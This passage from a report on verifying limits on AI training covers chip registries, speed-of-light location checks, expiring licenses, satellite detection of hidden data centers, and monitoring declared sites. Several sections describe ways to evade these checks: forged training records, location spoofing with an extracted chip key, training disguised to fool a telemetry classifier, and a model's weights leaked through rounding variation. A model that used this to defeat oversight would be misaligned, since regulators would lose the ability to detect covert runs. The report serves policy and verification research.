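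World totals are too imprecise for this purpose, because a 1 percent error in a stock of 15 million is 150,000 chips, five times what the 10^26 run needs. The auditor would have to match individual serial numbers, and could do much of that by sampling. If 29,000 of the 15 million chips have gone to a hidden site, a random sample of about 1,550 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and would include three on average. But if owners also cannot produce 1 percent of honestly held chips, because of lost paperwork or unrecorded repairs, the same sample would include about fifteen of those too. The auditor would have to investigate all eighteen, so better record-keeping by honest owners would make the hidden chips much easier to find.

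Registries work only if inspectors can tell a working chip from a dummy with a serial number sticker. In the Super Micro case, the serial numbers on display were apparently genuine. A chip with a built-in key can prove its identity by signing a random message, which a dummy server cannot do.

### Location from the speed of light

The same key makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. The server times the exchange. Because no signal can outrun light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

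maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. In 10 milliseconds, a signal can travel 2,000 km out and back, so a chip whose reply arrives in that time is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious verifier might use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in empty space, in case part of the route is by radio, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, that limit still rules out mainland China and Hainan, which are more than 1,800 km away.

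The measured distance is an upper limit, because cable detours and equipment delays can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is, but it cannot seem nearer. For example, a chip 600 km away, on a 900 km cable route with 2 milliseconds of processing, would reply in 11 milliseconds and get a limit of 1,100 km. With several landmarks, the verifier knows the chip lies where all the circles overlap.

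Near a border, the test needs much shorter delays. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side, or within 1 millisecond under the stricter speed assumption. Even a data center that really was in Hanoi would need a good connection to reply that quickly.

The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine near the landmark answer in the chip's place. The test can't locate a chip that never replies, although a registry would still show who was last responsible for it.

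Location checks are only indirectly useful for detecting covert training. They can show a verifier that 29,000 chips are in one place, possibly one that is not on any list of declared sites. Because they do not reveal what the chips are computing, they would miss a company that trains in secret at the address where it registered its chips.

### Licenses that expire

An operating license would let the verifier act on a failed check. The manufacturer or a regulator would sign a license for a set period or number of operations, and the chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid one. Before renewing the license, the issuer could require a location check or a visit. James Petrie proposed a version in 2024 that relies on changes to the chip's firmware, its built-in software, and lets the owner load each license by hand, so the chip never has to be online.

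The length of the license determines how much computing a violator can do after disappearing with the chips. Suppose 29,000 H100s, which perform about 10^24 operations a day, disappeared just after a renewal. With a 30-day license, they could complete 3×10^25 operations before it expired. That is less than a third of the threshold in the American state laws but three times the EU's. To keep the total at 10^25, licenses would have to expire after about 10 days. Larger clusters would need even shorter licenses, and each renewal is another chance for an administrative mistake to halt an honest customer's work.

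Older chips would need a firmware update that their owners have good reason to refuse. On new chips, the license system would have to resist tampering by an owner who has physical possession of the hardware and years to work on it. This is a harder requirement than most computer security has to meet, and nobody has yet shown that a license system can meet it at scale.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

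Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group brought a matching bill to the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists its main provisions: the Commerce Department must require location verification for advanced chips, manufacturers must report credible information about diversion, and the department must study further safeguards. These provisions do not require operating licenses.

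The Senate put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defense act, along with two other bills on chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that support grew in November amid scrutiny of Nvidia, whose relationship with Megaspeed one senator cited as a security concern. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include all three bills in the final text. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Congress still had to pass the defense act, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could turn out much weaker, depending on how the department writes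 the rules.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced fleet monitoring software as an optional service and stated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026, it made the software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from machine data and communication delays. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as xAI's Colossus alone had by March 2025.

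The software has gaps. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia has not said what happens to those who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's technical description says that the cryptographic identity check works only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The check therefore doesn't cover the older Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024. This seems to be a limit of the service more than of the hardware, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

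BIS has begun to collect some of the information that a registry would hold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS's November rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. BIS will learn who the first buyer is from license applications, but to learn where the chips go next, it will need something like the notice of ownership transfers that CNAS recommends.

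### Objections to tracking

The privacy objection comes mainly from companies, since few individuals own chips of this class. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than location, including each chip's power draw, temperature and level of use. A rival or a foreign government could use such data to learn when a company was training and on what scale. A location check needs only a signed reply and a measurement of how long the reply took. Lawmakers could require the location check and leave the other data collection optional, but a verifier looking for a hidden run would also want the usage data.

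Operating licenses raise more serious security worries than monitoring does. Nvidia points out that its monitoring program can only read data and that anyone can inspect its source code. That is a reasonable defense of monitoring, but not of licenses, which work only if somebody outside the data center can withhold permission to compute. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licenses to smugglers, and a government that controlled the key could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI developers. Dividing control of the key among several countries would reduce the danger, but one of them could then block renewals. China might also object to such licenses. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

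Chipmakers also objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia has weakened that argument by imposing tracking on its own customers. Concerns about cost and delay remain. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, and resellers expect to bear some of the burden too. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He would still install Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get their licenses approved. CNAS proposes a similar bargain, in which foreign buyers may import chips if they periodically prove the chips are not in China.

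## Finding undeclared data centers

Chips that have dropped out of the sales records still need a building with a large power supply and cooling. Researchers outside government have become good at measuring such buildings from public evidence, but they have practiced mostly on sites whose owners advertise them.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually starts with a company announcement, a local news story or a social media post. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. They looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land with likely buildings on it, and confirmed the owner by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

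Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises using images with pixels no wider than 50 centimeters, and even sharper images to see the small fans on some chillers. The features vary between countries. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors, so an analyst used to American sites could miss them.

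Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is too coarse to show cooling fans, but Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days in clear weather. Analysts use them to date the land clearing and roof construction, then buy sharper images to study the cooling equipment. In the United States, operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. These figures can indicate a site's peak power demand because operators often install enough backup power to cover it, although this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

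The analyst then converts cooling into power, and power into chips:

power of computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. For seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied.

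Suppose an analyst finds chillers with a total capacity of 50 MW beside an unidentified building. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the computing equipment could draw about 45 MW. An H100 draws 0.7 kW by itself and about 1.5 kW with its share of the server and network. The building could therefore hold about 30,000 H100s, enough for the 10^26 FLOP run.

Based on the specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. In practice, the estimates have been closer. Epoch AI used to report that they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it had a reference figure, and it now reports that they fall between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. If the estimate for the example building is equally accurate, the building would hold between 26,000 and 39,000 chips. But Epoch AI tuned its model partly on the same reference figures, so the narrower range is not an independent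 test of accuracy. The reference figures also come from sites with some public record, which a hidden site might not have.

Misidentifying equipment causes much larger errors. The model first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, have no obvious fans outside to count, yet Epoch AI says Amazon's design can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as computing equipment gives off more heat per square meter.

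### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a large campus in Inner Mongolia, using seven high-resolution images and other sources. The images give some evidence of whether a building is finished and whether it is operating. Satellites record different colors a moment apart, so a spinning fan shows up as colored streaks.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated power of computing equipment |
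|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1's cooling towers; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW |

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from cooling capacity that the campus can support up to 286 MW of AI computing equipment. The researchers excluded one of the three zones because it lacked the cooling capacity typical of AI. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the estimate covers four heavily cooled buildings, one of them not yet operating, and that the researchers checked it against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the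 backup generators (230 MW). Both figures are within about 20 percent of the cooling estimate, which is good agreement for an estimate made from satellite imagery.

The remaining steps are less certain. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the whole surrounding development zone. That lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, and gives about 170 MW for the three already operating. If Huawei had filled every rack, those three would draw about 224 MW.

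The chips are not visible from above, so the estimate for Horinger relies on Huawei's sales to infer their type. It comes to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives that site 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. Chips as efficient as those would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents on Horinger's 170 MW. Two sites with identical cooling could therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in computing performance, and an analyst who found a hidden site would not know whether it held Chinese chips or smuggled American ones.

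Huawei developed Horinger openly. Land clearing began after an official ceremony, and the local government announced in September 2026 that Building 2 had passed a completion filing. But satellite images of an equally visible site can still fail to show who owns and uses its chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in the same region with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger, and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

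### Open sites and disguised sites

Public catalogs are still far from complete. Pilz and colleagues thought their 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers captured 10 to 20 percent of those that existed. Epoch AI's separate catalog of data centers covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

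That is rapid progress for a nonprofit, and most of the data centers still missing from the catalog probably operate openly. The catalog began with the United States and concentrates on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it has probably missed the most among sites below 100 MW. The figure also depends on an estimate of how many chips manufacturers have sold worldwide, and its range is so wide that a hidden site with 29,000 chips would not noticeably change it.

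Searches for data centers usually start from announcements and news stories, which may not exist for a disguised site. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. For example, its study of a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, includes a May 2024 image of two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. The developer, Khazna, announced the project five months later. Before then, an analyst could not have told from the image that a data center was planned there.

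The images became much more useful once Khazna had made its plans public. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A verifier could check a declared site's reported progress in the same way, but not a hidden site's, because its operator publishes no progress reports.

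The order of construction makes early recognition harder still. Builders put up the frame, roof and walls before they install most of the cooling equipment and substations. For much of that time the building could be mistaken for a warehouse, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that foundations sometimes show where rows of racks will go. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation. Cooling units usually appear during that period, so an analyst already watching the building has a chance to identify it before training begins.

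At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists quotes for high-resolution satellite imagery, one pass over China would cost about $140 million. Major powers have their own satellites, so their main difficulty would be deciding which buildings to examine closely. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings large enough for a 50 MW data center, and five of them secretly contain one. A program that found four of the five but also flagged 1 percent of the other buildings would produce about 200 false alarms. Anything available today is probably less accurate, because the federation describes automated detection of data centers as still mainly conceptual.

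A duty to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW would shorten the list, because any undeclared one the verifier found would be a violation, whatever it was computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such a rule would be politically difficult, since it would cover the data centers that run governments' classified networks and inspectors would spend much of their time at sites with no AI chips.

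### Heat, power, water and purchases

Thermal cameras can add evidence about a building that already looks suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, may be able to detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Its thermal images have 3.5-meter pixels. Those of the older Landsat-8 have 100-meter pixels, so a whole data hall may fill only a few of them. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell whether a data center has started operating, but a drone needs access to the airspace above the site.

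However, foundries and cement works also give off heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a capable state would probably also find it fairly easy to hide the differences between the cooling of AI chips and that of ordinary servers. Thermal images are therefore most useful when a data center is poorly disguised. For example, 40 MW of heat day and night would need explaining at a supposed warehouse but not at a smelter.

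Grid records are strong evidence for a domestic regulator, who can order utilities to list their largest customers and then look for loads that don't fit the stated business. Some utilities publish useful details without being ordered to. In July 2024, the Memphis utility released a satellite image marked with the substations for xAI's Colossus and their capacities. Foreign verifiers can't count on such help if the utility's government is hiding the run, and would have to rely on intelligence operations or on counting power lines.

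*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that small data centers would be hard to find by their power use, since a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. It suggests that detection could be effective for data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips, but would still be less reliable than tracking the chips. The 29,000-chip site falls between those two sizes. These judgments assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. For companies, the paper suggests that looking for data centers may be enough.

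A data center that generates power on site avoids the utility, but its generating equipment can be visible from the air. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, where the permits under discussion covered 15. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation and says that satellite images could also have revealed it, because such turbines have distinctive exhaust stacks. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. However, the power plant doesn't have to be next to the computers. Epoch AI found that xAI had put the turbines for Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi.

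*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts of electricity for a group of sites, though not easily. It notes that the U.S. Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

Water use is a clue only at some sites, so low use doesn't rule out a data center. A data center with cooling towers sheds heat by evaporating water, which takes about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. If all the heat from 38 MW of equipment left this way, the site would use about 1,400 cubic meters of water a day, enough to supply a small town. A water company would notice that, though it might not if the operator pumped from a river or a private well. Air-cooled chillers use far less water, but they need more electricity, and their fans have to be outdoors, where analysts can count them in satellite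 images.

Supplier records for chillers, transformers and diesel generators are better for checking a suspect building than for drawing up a list of suspects. An order for 50 MW of cooling would be suspicious if it came from a company registered as a furniture distributor. But factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers buy the same equipment, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the power data centers use serves work other than AI.

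### Mines and factories

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, briefly consider two kinds of hidden site on land. One is a mine or excavated cavity with its own power supply, which the operator disguises as a mining or civil engineering project. The other is an ordinary industrial building, which they consider the easiest of all to hide because equipment arrives in normal shipments, workers come and go without attracting notice, and little about the construction looks unusual.

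Putting a data center underground hides its chips, cooling units and generators from overhead cameras, but the operator still has to remove the heat. Over 100 days, 38 MW of equipment releases enough heat to warm about 7.5 million cubic meters of rock by 20°C. Heat spreads through rock too slowly for the tunnel walls to absorb that much, so air or water has to carry it to the surface. A verifier should therefore look for large ventilation shafts, cooling towers or warm streams at a mine that produces too little ore to need them. Digging a new cavity also leaves piles of excavated rock, which an operator can avoid by using an old mine.

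A working factory is good cover for an undeclared data center because it already has a substation, cooling equipment and truck traffic. A verifier would have to show that the factory used more power than its output required, which takes production figures as well as images. A conventional data center may be the best cover, since analysts would expect to see its power supply, generators and cooling. Satellite images can confirm that the building is a data center, but finding out whether some of its halls contain AI chips would usually take an inspection or information from someone who worked there.

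### Sites under the sea

Underwater data centers exist, but only on a small scale. Microsoft kept a 240 kW steel capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Highlander, a Chinese company, runs commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, that would take 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

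Powering and cooling an undersea data center would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry far larger loads and the sea is cold. Maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians make many common repairs by hand, such as reseating optical connectors or cleaning dust from fibers. Microsoft's capsule had an eighth of the server failures of a comparable site on land, partly because Microsoft had filled it with dry nitrogen, but the nitrogen would not prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install large numbers of spare chips and connections instead of making repairs, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

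Once the site was running, its heat would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water from

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing).

If a data center 100 meters wide releases 200 MW of heat into a layer of seawater 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters a second limits the warming to 0.3°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and many coastal currents are faster. A lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor hiding place, because nearly still water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

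Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and an underwater microphone might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the suspected country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would also need sonar images of the seabed to confirm what was there. The vehicles that take these images are noisy enough for an alert coast guard to detect, and an agreement would have to authorize them explicitly.

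Construction of an undersea data center would be much easier to notice. It would take the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls as building full-size submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and satellites can watch their shipyards. Around 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the data center would need. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting. Repairs would later bring vessels back to the same site. The biggest gap is that a state could lay the cable before monitoring began. It could also pass the cable off as part of an ordinary commercial project.

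Teague and colleagues conclude that undersea sites are possible but much less likely than hidden ones on land. A data center in a mine or factory may be easier to detect once it is running, but they think the greater difficulty of hiding undersea construction probably outweighs this. A verifier with limited resources should therefore spend most of them on industrial buildings. Tracking a few dozen cable ships takes few resources by comparison and would cover much of the remaining risk.

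## Checking what declared data centers are running

A company that owns a large declared data center can hide a training run there by passing it off as work for customers. The building, its power supply and the chips' serial numbers and locations would all match the official records. To catch the run, a verifier has to learn what the chips are computing, preferably without seeing the company's models or its customers' data.

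### How training differs from inference

Training and inference differ most clearly in how much the chips communicate. During training, chips working on the same model must keep combining their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of gradients takes up about 1 TB at one byte per weight. During inference, separate copies of the model exchange almost no data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a server rack with the computing power of about 100 H100s takes in about 20 KB of text a second, while the cables between racks can carry about 400 GB a second. Those cables could move the gradients in 2.5 seconds. If a verifier limited each rack to 100 KB a second, which would still leave room for text, the same transfer would take nearly four months.

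The difference in data traffic between training and inference is smaller inside a rack, because chips that share one large model exchange a lot of data during inference too. Developers have also found ways to train with much less communication.

Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore more energy. A power meter cannot show this ratio directly, because an inference cluster may draw as much power by processing more tokens. A training job holds gradients and other working data in memory as well as the weights, and it regularly saves copies of the whole model. It occupies the same group of chips for weeks or months, whereas the load from customers usually rises and falls with the time of day.

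### Snapshots and training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way for inspectors to work out afterwards what a chip had been training, and many current proposals build on it. Shavit assumed that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply.

In his design, the chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes but does not reveal the data, and keeps the hash where the developer cannot alter it. The developer must also keep a record of each training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model from various stages. At first the verifier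 receives only hashes of this record.

Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 5×10^25 FLOP, and a company with 200,000 H100s secretly uses 29,000 of them for a run of 10^26. During the last 30 days of the run, every snapshot shows a model that is already over the limit. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot is

share of chips used × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days)).

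The run uses 14.5 percent of the chips, and each of those has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one snapshot in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 13.8 percent chance of having taken a snapshot during the run, and an inspector who examines 16 random chips has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that took part. Shavit estimated that a worldwide search for runs of 10^25 FLOP, among ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

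The inspector goes to the data center, or the company sends the selected chips to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for tampering. Shavit thought this physical check was necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, though doing so usually damages the chip.

The company must then produce a training record that accounts for each hash. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and tests whether the result is close enough to the company's version:

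distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights < tolerance.

If the record passes, the verifier can add up the run's computation and see that it exceeded the limit. If the company has no record that passes, that alone is grounds for suspicion.

### Why a record is hard to authenticate

The verifier needs a tolerance because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights. Chips add numbers in parallel and round the results, so adding them in a different order changes the last digits, and the differences grow with each step. But a generous tolerance can let a forged record pass. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking training, warns that tests which reduce a whole segment of training to a single distance can be vulnerable, especially when the segment is long. It compares gradients instead, and sets its tolerance from the differences that honest reruns produce on different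 hardware.

Forgery is a bigger problem than rounding. Shavit adapted a method called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model. In that setting, the forger is an outsider who has never seen the real training record, and researchers had already defeated the original checks there. A company hiding a run is harder to catch because it has the real record and may be willing to use more computing power to forge a false one than it used on the run itself.

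Shavit proposed several defenses. The verifier could require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, so that a company could not present one long run as a series of short ones. It could make the company commit to its data and settings before training starts. It could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. He did not claim that these defenses solved the problem, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged code and data as an open problem.

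The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that reduces the computation needed for checking. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of layers and, during training, commits to hashes of the data passing between them. Afterwards, a secure processor recomputes only the blocks the checker selects. AFTUNE is for customers who pay a company to adapt a model and want proof that the company did the work. A hidden run has no such customer, so a verifier would still need the snapshots to learn that the run existed.

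### Reading the chips' own sensors

Since 2023, researchers have proposed checks that require less of the developer than a full training record. Few have gone beyond small trials.

| Method | Furthest stage reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Tests on servers with up to eight chips | Readings that the owner cannot falsify |
| Compute accounting | Outline | Good estimates of what each job needs |
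| Re-running inference | Prototypes | A smaller margin for unexplained differences |
| Hashing network traffic | Software simulation | Hardware, and physical security around the site |
| Finding divided cloud jobs | Algorithm on paper | Trials on real records, and a duty to share them |

The best-tested method uses measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. They trained a classifier to recognize training from these measurements alone. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, and taking the measurements did not noticeably slow the chips.

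They also tried to fool the classifier over five rounds by disguising training jobs, retraining it on the disguises, and testing it on disguises it had not seen. Its average accuracy on the unseen disguises was 95.2 percent, excluding attacks by someone who knew how it worked. Against such an attacker, it detected between 43 and 87 percent. It did best on disguised jobs that used several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent of them. That is encouraging because a large run has to use many chips, but the biggest test used eight chips and the run in the example uses 29,000.

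False alarms would add up in a real data center. The classifier labeled 3 percent of the 30-second samples that contained no training as training. If those errors were spread evenly, a chip that never trained anything would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to judge each chip on samples from hours or days, which would help only if the same kinds of non-training work did not keep causing errors.

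All these results assume the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software can report false numbers, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would have to protect and sign its measurements. This is less of a problem for a cloud company that monitors its tenants, because the tenants do not control the underlying machine.

### Compute accounting

A verifier can check whether the declared jobs add up to everything the data center could have done, rather than checking what each chip is doing. Baker and colleagues propose combining two measurements. Secure computers would re-run parts of the declared jobs to confirm that the jobs are real and measure how much computing they needed. Power meters and similar sensors would show how much work the whole site did.

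The following invented example covers a data center with 100,000 H100s over a 30-day month.

| Entry (invented figures) | Million chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 | 100% |
| Declared inference | 46 | 64% |
| Declared training, within the rules | 14 | 19% |
| Repairs and idle time | 6 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 6 | 8% |

The unexplained time equals about 8,300 chips running all month. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 2.9×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the European Union's threshold but well below the American ones.

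If the inference figure could be wrong by 10 percent, or 4.6 million chip-hours, the unexplained time could be as high as 10.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The accounts would still rule out a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need 29 percent of this site's capacity.

Larger sites need much more precise accounts. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and the same run would use only 2.6 percent of that capacity. If inference again made up 64 percent of the work, a 10 percent error in the inference entry would equal the capacity of about 70,000 H100s, more than twice what the run needs.

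The company has a reason to exaggerate how much computing its legitimate jobs require, so the verifier should base the estimate on an efficient way of running them. Baker and colleagues list this estimate, and the expected power use, as unsolved research problems. The verifier should also check that chips reported as idle are idle. If 8,300 supposedly idle chips were busy and each drew an extra 0.5 kW, the site would use about 4 MW more than the company's accounts implied.

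Chips that generate text often spend time waiting for their memory, so a machine that appears fully used may still have spare capacity for arithmetic. A verifier could therefore check memory too, by filling the unused part with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A chip that had overwritten the data could not return the pieces in time. The check must be very precise because a hidden model can be small. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that to exclude a 1 GB model from a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, a verifier would have to account for all but 0.005 percent of the memory.

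### Re-running declared inference

Compute accounting depends on confirming that the declared inference took place. The company declares which model and software it uses and keeps the questions and answers. The verifier then reruns a random sample of the questions through the declared model and compares the answers. If one answer in a thousand did not come from that model, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. This holds however many answers the data center produced, so checking a large site takes hardly more computation than checking a small one.

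Rounding errors are a problem here too, because an honest rerun may produce a slightly different answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that this gives a cheater plausible deniability. A company could also hide information in the variation that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that this variation leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a 1 TB model this way in less than three days.

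Repeating the computation exactly would close most of that gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results each time, reportedly with little loss of speed. The company being checked would also have to record details such as which questions the chips processed together, because these affect rounding in the calculations.

Other techniques reduce the need for reruns. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes checks that take milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier cryptographic proofs, but these checks apply only to inference. Secure hardware can also sign a statement of which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that several infrastructure providers already have suitable hardware, and judges that companies could comply if a regulator made such statements compulsory within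 two or three years. It finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that provides signed statements.

None of these checks can reveal a job that the company never declared. To find one, a verifier who has confirmed every declared answer still needs the compute accounts or a complete record of what left the building.

### Monitoring traffic without shared trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose such a record. Their gateway device, placed on every data line between the chips and the outside world, would hash all the traffic. The company would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. Later the verifier could pick some hashes and require the company to show, in a secure facility, that a declared job had produced the matching traffic.

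Two rival states are unlikely to trust the same processor, because either might suspect the other of tampering with its design or manufacture, so in this system each relies only on its own. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fiber with no computing ability, gives the company an identical copy of everything it sends. The company can recompute the hashes and confirm that no other information is leaving. The company then retransmits the hashes on a fixed schedule to remove any message hidden in their timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the company has not changed them.

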